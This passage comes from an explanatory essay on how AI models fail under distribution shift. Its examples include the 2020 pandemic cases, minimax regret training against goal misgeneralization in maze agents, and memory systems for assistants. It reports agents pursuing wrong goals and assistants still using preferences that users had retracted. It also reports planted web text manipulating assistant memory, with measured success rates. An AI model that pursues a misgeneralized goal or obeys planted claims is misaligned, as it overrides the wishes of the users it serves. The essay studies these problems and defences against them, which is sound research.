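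In 2020, people also oversaw many of the models. American Express's staff overrode the fraud system, Instacart's engineers retrained their models within weeks, and the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts. Any of these interventions could have stopped a failure from spreading. Shah and colleagues describe a future with many powerful AI systems, in which people might not be able to step in so easily. The lack of a documented cascade in 2020 is therefore only weak evidence against one in that future.

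### Failures are news and quiet successes are not

The press accounts of 2020 share some of their sources. *Automation is in a tailspin* (2020), Genetic Literacy Project's extract from Heaven's *MIT Technology Review* article, attributes the phrase in its title to Pactera Edge, an AI consultancy. Gizmodo's article also relies on a Pactera Edge executive. The two articles' apparent agreement may therefore partly reflect the view of one company, which earns money when clients need help with their models. The next sentence of the extract mentions other people whose automated systems were just about holding up with occasional manual corrections, but the headline omits this.

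VentureBeat interviewed an executive at Capgemini, a large consultancy, about a year into the pandemic. He described clients struggling to predict frozen food sales and disruptions to supplies of industrial parts. He named no clients and gave no error rates, so readers cannot check the cases or tell how many other clients had no such trouble.

A hypothetical example shows how much selective reporting can distort the apparent failure rate. Suppose 1,000 companies each use one predictive model, and 100 of the models fail badly in a crisis. If journalists hear about 20% of the failures but only 1% of the models that keep working, they will know of 20 failures and 9 successes. About 69% of the models they hear about will have failed, although the true rate is 10%. Collecting more reports in the same way would not correct this bias.

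Some failures also go unreported. A company may keep quiet to protect its reputation, or it may not know about the failure. Customers complain when a bank declines their card, but nobody complains about a fraud the model let through until someone notices the money is missing. The cancer centre whose model stopped flagging many high-risk patients was unlikely to make the news in 2020, because the effect was that prompts didn't appear. Incident reports therefore favour sudden and annoying failures, and they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

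Press reports also over-represent failures that companies have at least partly fixed. Instacart and American Express both described their problems after making progress on fixing them, when the story reflected well on their engineers. A company that was still unable to fix its model after the summer of 2020 would have had less reason to talk to a reporter.

Teradata also claimed a success, telling Gizmodo that it had kept its banking models accurate while mobile payments at one financial client rose fifteenfold. The claim is one sentence in a long article about failures, with no accuracy figure or client name. When Gen X finally went live at American Express, the team's best hope was that customers would not notice anything. As far as the team could tell, nobody did, and outsiders know about the launch because Tech Brew happened to be running a series on how algorithms work.

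## Trials of remedies

In the cases from 2020, people noticed that a model no longer suited current conditions and then repaired it or switched it off. Researchers have tried to automate parts of this work, from detecting the change to deciding when a model should stop for human input.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A common check compares recent inputs with the training inputs and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose 5% of the requests in a scheduling assistant's training data mention a video call. At that rate, about 10 of the next 200 requests should mention one, but the developers count 20. If the rate were still 5%, a count of 20 or more would occur only about 3 times in 1,000, so the requests have probably changed.

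The check can also raise too many alarms. A developer who tracks 100 features of the input every week, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, should expect about one false alarm a week. With enough data, the check detects changes too small to matter. Among a million requests, a rise from 5% to 5.1% in how often a feature appears is well beyond chance, but few developers would retrain a model because of it.

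A test like this could have caught the rise in missing laboratory tests at the Pennsylvania cancer centre. It would miss the change in Alice's case if the assistant's only input is her request. Suppose she makes the same 40 requests, word for word, in the spring of 2019 and the spring of 2020. Most of the right answers have changed from a restaurant to a video call, but a test that compares only inputs cannot detect this because the requests are identical.

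To detect that change, the developers need to know which bookings were right. These correct answers, called labels, often arrive late. EDF could check its forecast of electricity demand a day later, but the cancer centre's model predicted death within 180 days, so a full check of its predictions from 1 March 2020 had to wait until the end of August.

Alice reacts within seconds, but her reaction can be misleading. She eventually gives in to the assistant in the bad dialogue, so the dialogue would look like a success in a log that records only the final booking.

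### Retraining on newer data

Once new labels arrive, the developers can retrain the model, but old data can slow its adjustment. Suppose Alice's record contains 200 restaurant meetings, and from March 2020 she has two video calls a week. A model that always picks her more frequent choice needs 201 video calls to switch, which takes almost two years. If it uses only her last 20 meetings, it switches after 11 calls, in the sixth week. Instacart's engineers shortened their training window for the same reason. In both cases, Alice has to overrule the assistant every time until it switches.

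Some methods are meant to prepare a model for change before the new labels exist. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues tested several of them on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022). Four hours after each patient's admission, neural networks predicted four outcomes: death within a week, a stay of more than three further days, the need for a ventilator within a day, and sepsis within a week.

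The researchers first measured the problem by training networks on patients from 2008–2010 and testing them on later ones. AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, fell most for sepsis in 2017–2019, by 0.090. Among 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, the old model would miss about one more case than it did in 2008–2010.

To compare methods, Guo and colleagues trained on all the data from 2008 to 2016 and again tested on 2017–2019, treating each three-year group as a separate environment. One method was designed to learn a representation of patients for which the same prediction rule works best in every period. Another gave extra weight to the period with the largest errors. Others were designed to make the network's internal representations of patients from different periods similar, in one case by training it so that a second network could not identify the period.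 Some versions could also use between 100 and 1,500 patient records from 2017–2019 without their outcomes, as a hospital could while waiting for those outcomes.

None of this produced a more robust model than ordinary training on the same data. Some versions did slightly better and others slightly worse, and adding more unlabelled records made no meaningful difference. Newer labelled data helped more. Ordinary training on 2008–2016 raised the AUROC on the latest patients by up to 0.049 over training on 2008–2010 alone. The resulting models still scored up to 0.071 lower than networks trained on patients from 2017–2019, although not for every outcome. A hospital could close that gap with current labels, but it would have to wait for them.

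These results come from one hospital whose data ended before the pandemic, so they concern gradual change. But the *Wild-Time* benchmark, described earlier, also found no method consistently better than ordinary training.

The special methods have a more basic weakness in Alice's case. They favour rules that hold in every training period, and "book a restaurant" held every year from 2016 to 2019, so they would tend to keep it. None of those years had a pandemic, so dividing them into more periods would not have revealed that the rule depended on the absence of one.

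Recalibration adjusts a model's predicted probabilities to match recent outcomes and usually needs far fewer labels than retraining. It would suit a model like NOCOS, which ranked patients adequately but overestimated their risk of death. It generally cannot repair a fall in AUROC, because the usual adjustments do not change how the model ranks patients.

Retraining on the right answers may also leave an old preference in place, as it did in Brown and Young's mazes.

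### Training where the agent falls furthest short

Developers can also train a system on more varied situations before they release it. Langosco and colleagues did this by moving the coin in some CoinRun levels, but they already knew which feature to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines a way to find useful training situations automatically.

Ordinary training optimises an agent's average score over a fixed mix of situations. Minimax regret training adds a second procedure, called an adversary, that repeatedly selects the situations where the agent's regret is largest, and the agent trains on those. Regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score.

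In an invented example, agents have to find cheese in a maze, and in 99% of training mazes the cheese is in the corner. One agent always goes to the corner. Another looks for the cheese wherever it is, but is a little clumsy and loses 0.02 points in every maze.

| Agent | Regret, cheese in corner | Regret, cheese elsewhere | Average regret in training | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the corner | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
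| Looks for the cheese | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The agent with the wrong goal does better on average, but its largest regret is much higher, so the adversary would keep giving it mazes with the cheese elsewhere until it learned to look for the cheese.

The paper proves a general version of both points. Training never finds a perfect agent, so suppose it stops within some small margin of the best average score, where scores run from 0 to 1. If the fraction of mazes that separate the two goals is no larger than that margin, the agent may pursue the wrong goal. Minimax regret training rules this out. If an agent's largest regret is within a small margin of the lowest achievable, its average score after release is within the same margin of the best possible, whatever the new mix of situations. This is because the adversary could have chosen the new mix, so the agent's regret on it can't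 exceed its largest regret.

The guarantee assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its situation. It weakens if something relevant is hidden, as the pandemic might be from Alice's assistant.

Using regret rather than the raw score also keeps the adversary from wasting time on mazes where walls cut off the cheese and no agent could score. An adversary looking for low scores would favour these mazes, but their regret is zero.

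### What happened in the maze experiments

The researchers tested the idea in three kinds of maze similar to those described earlier: one with cheese usually in the corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and one with keys and chests. The share of training mazes that separated the right goal from the wrong one ranged from zero to 10%, with further runs at 100% for comparison.

Ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until exceptions made up about 10% of the training data in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish mazes. Relying on a few exceptions in the data is therefore risky. Alice's phone call during flu was one meeting in 201, or about 0.5%, which is below both thresholds.

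The regret-based methods needed fewer exceptions in most cases. In the corner mazes, all of them produced agents that looked for the cheese when 1% of training mazes had it outside the corner. The simplest method stored high-regret mazes and trained on them repeatedly. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also made new mazes by slightly changing stored ones. When ACCEL could calculate the best possible score exactly, it worked in all three kinds of maze even if only one training maze in 100,000 separated the goals.

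Developers can rarely calculate the best possible score outside a simple game. A more practical version estimated it from the highest score the agent had ever achieved in the same maze. In mazes with keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training because the estimate could be too low. For example, if a maze has three chests but the agent spends so long collecting keys that it has never opened more than one, the estimated best score is 1, and the regret appears to be zero when it is really 2.

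All the methods work only if training can include mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. The simplest method can only repeat mazes that have already turned up, so it fails if the cheese is in the corner in all of them. ACCEL could succeed even when the original data had no mazes with the cheese elsewhere, but only if its changes included moving the cheese.

To prepare Alice's assistant, a developer in 2019 would have needed a simulator that could produce a pandemic. A developer who varied only the weather, Alice's budget and the distance to the restaurant would have missed it. A language model could probably have suggested an epidemic, given the text about 1918 in its training data. But the simulator also needs the right answer for each new situation, and the paper assumes that the reward is reliable in rare cases. A simulated Alice who still wanted Thai Noodle during an epidemic would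 have reinforced the wrong behaviour.

### Acting only where the rules agree

If the training data can't distinguish the right rule from the wrong ones, the assistant can still ask what to do. One approach is to keep every plausible rule that fits the past data and act without asking only when they all lead to the same action.

The rules from Alice's record, for example, are "book a restaurant", "book what she prefers" and "book a restaurant unless she has flu". On an ordinary evening in 2019, all three lead to a restaurant, so the assistant books one. In April 2020, if the assistant knows about the pandemic, following her preference could mean arranging a video call, while the other two rules still lead to a restaurant. Because the rules now disagree, the assistant asks Alice.

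This approach avoids every mistake as long as the set includes a correct rule, but the set is hard to choose. If it contains every rule that fits the data, the rules will give different answers to almost any new request, and the assistant will ask almost every time. If it is too small, the rules may all give the same wrong answer. A practical substitute is to train several copies of a model and ask when their answers differ, but the copies may share the same bias. If the input doesn't mention the pandemic, nothing in it would make the rules' answers differ.

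A less strict approach compares how much a question would annoy the user with how much a mistake would. Suppose the assistant estimates a 0.2 probability that Alice's preference for restaurants has lapsed, and a wrong booking would annoy her ten times as much as a question.

Expected cost of booking without asking = 0.2 × 10 = 2

Expected cost of asking = 1

Asking saves 1 on average and is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.1. If the probability that the preference has lapsed is 0.95, for example, the assistant should arrange the video call without asking, since the chance of a mistake is only 0.05.

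Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a rule of this kind that also allows for wrong answers. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake without asking is greater than the chance of a wrong answer plus the ratio of the loss from asking to the loss from a mistake. If Alice's replies mislead the assistant 8% of the time, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.18, and asking reduces the expected loss by only 0.2 in the example.

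The calculation depends on how accurately the assistant estimates the chance that Alice's preference has lapsed. In April 2020, a model trained entirely before the pandemic might put that chance at 1%. It would then calculate the expected loss from a mistake as 0.1 and book Thai Noodle without asking.

### A memory system that asks

Hossain and colleagues built and tested a memory system, also called CAPTURE, that handles statements contradicting what an assistant has recorded about a user. Such a statement may reflect a real change of mind, but it may also be sarcasm, a wish that applies only in one setting, or text planted in a document to manipulate the assistant.

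For each new statement, the system assigns probabilities to six actions. It can keep the old belief, add a new one, narrow the old one to a particular setting, replace it, hold the new claim back until there is more evidence, or ask the user. It also asks whenever the probabilities are too evenly spread, meaning that their entropy (the sum of −*p* ln *p* over the six actions) exceeds 1.24.

That threshold is so high that the system doesn't ask even when it is exactly undecided between keeping and replacing a belief, which gives an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. Three equally likely actions give 1.10, which is still too low, but four give 1.39, which is enough. Under a rule based on expected loss, an even choice between two conflicting bookings would be the best possible reason to ask. The threshold is high partly because the developers set it to limit questions to about one turn in twelve.

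They tested the system on conversations with 96 simulated users. The table compares it with a method that favours the most recent statements and one that accepts only statements made directly by the user. All figures are percentages, and the last column shows planted claims that later influenced a reply.

| Method | Real changes followed | Harmless remarks mistaken for changes | Planted claims that succeeded |
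|---|---|---|---|
| Favour recent statements | 85.7 | 41.2 | 51.6 |
| Accept only the user's own statements | 74.1 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| CAPTURE | 83.5 | 8.9 | 11.5 |
| CAPTURE without questions | 79.9 | – | 16.5 |

Asking questions raised the share of real changes that CAPTURE followed by 3.6 percentage points. About 79% of its questions were warranted, and it asked in 70% of the cases where it should have. StateMem, a simpler system that replaces old records with new ones, gained even less from asking. Its share rose from 81.5% to 82.4% when it was allowed to ask about as often as CAPTURE.

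Most of the real changes that CAPTURE missed were ones the user had only hinted at. A question would help most in these cases, which resemble the unannounced changes in HorizonBench. Hossain and colleagues also ran CAPTURE on HorizonBench, where it could not ask questions. It scored 0.78 for revising beliefs, and the method that favours recent statements scored 0.79. Both scores are far above the best model's 52.8% in the original study, so the two studies' measures are evidently not comparable.

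CAPTURE could also be slow to update its record of Alice's preferences. It replaces a long-standing belief only after the user makes two confident statements in separate sessions, or three in one session. This protects her from a restaurant's web page that falsely claims she loves its curry. But after a single request for a video call, "prefers restaurants" could remain in the record, although the assistant would still have access to her latest message.

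The trial by Hossain and colleagues gives little evidence of how people react to questions. They collected conversations from 40 people over two to three weeks, then replayed them to the system. Whenever the system asked a question, the replay supplied an answer from the participant's earlier notes, so nobody could ignore the question, misread it or get annoyed.

### Recording whether a preference still holds

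*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model to read the user's history and write short records for the assistant. Each record contains a claim, the evidence for it, the situations it applies to and its status. A preference can be active, superseded by a later one, or retracted because the user has asked the assistant to stop using it. CUPMem, described earlier, also marks old entries, but HabitusMem writes a new set of records for each request and includes only what is relevant to that request.

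In April 2020, Alice's records might list "meets friends in restaurants" as superseded and "prefers video calls" as active, with the note "during the pandemic". The assistant could use the note to judge when to reconsider the preference for video calls.

Lu and colleagues wrote ten short test cases for each kind of change to check whether assistants obey such labels. Both assistants they tested answered nine of the ten questions about superseded preferences correctly. For retracted preferences, one assistant answered one question correctly and the other answered two, although the records marked the retraction in all ten cases. When the researchers removed the labels and kept plain notes, the first assistant answered eight questions about superseded preferences correctly and none about retracted ones.

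The retraction failures occurred even though the assistant had a record telling it not to use the preference. They closely resemble the pattern in Alice's story, but ten multiple-choice questions is a small sample, and the assistants never had to respond to a user's objection. Notes about where a preference applies also worked unevenly. When a preference applied only with a partner present and the user was alone, one assistant answered all ten questions correctly and the other only two.

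In a larger test with 5,000 questions, one of the two assistants scored 53.7% with HabitusMem and 48.9% with the best competing memory system. It scored 56.9% when it read the full history, which was about 60 times longer than HabitusMem's records, so the records left out some useful evidence. Removing the training examples that taught HabitusMem to update old records made little difference in this test. Accuracy rose slightly for one assistant and fell slightly for the other.

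The system also has a practical weakness for someone in Alice's position, because in that test it kept only the beginning of any history too long for it to process. For a user with years of records, this would discard the most recent events, including the start of a pandemic. In a second test on ordering and booking tasks, it kept both the beginning and the latest interactions. Lu and colleagues have not yet tested it on scheduling.

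### When everyone has to be asked at once

Questions take little effort to answer when they are rare and each user answers their own, but they pile up when a small staff has to answer them and one change affects every case. Suppose a company's system handles 10,000 requests an hour and refers 5% of them to staff who can answer 600 an hour. The staff can keep up with these 500 referrals. If a sudden change raises the share to 30%, they receive 3,000 an hour, and after the first hour they have four hours of work waiting.

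When a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo said that a spike in its driverless taxis' requests for confirmation delayed responses, which added to congestion. Hospital staff also have to respond to sepsis alerts, and the University of Michigan paused its alerts when nurses reported that there were too many.

CAPTURE's threshold might not prevent such a surge. The developers chose it to keep questions below one turn in twelve in their validation data, but a change that made the system uncertain about most users could push the rate higher. A strict limit on questions would prevent this, but the assistant would then need something safe to do when it was uncertain and could not ask. For example, Alice's assistant could reserve a time with Bob and leave the place open until she replies.

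### Legal duties after release

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, and to report serious incidents. Organisations that use the systems must monitor them according to the supplier's instructions and suspend use if they have reason to think a system poses a serious risk. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

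The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts detecting financial fraud, so the credit scoring entry would not cover a model like American Express's. An ordinary scheduling assistant isn't on the list either.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as certain malfunctions. Guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024 explains how manufacturers can get planned updates to an AI model authorised in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes it plans, such as retraining on data from new patients, and how it will test each one. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A draft from January 2025 adds recommendations on monitoring a model's performance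 in use, but FDA guidance is not legally binding.
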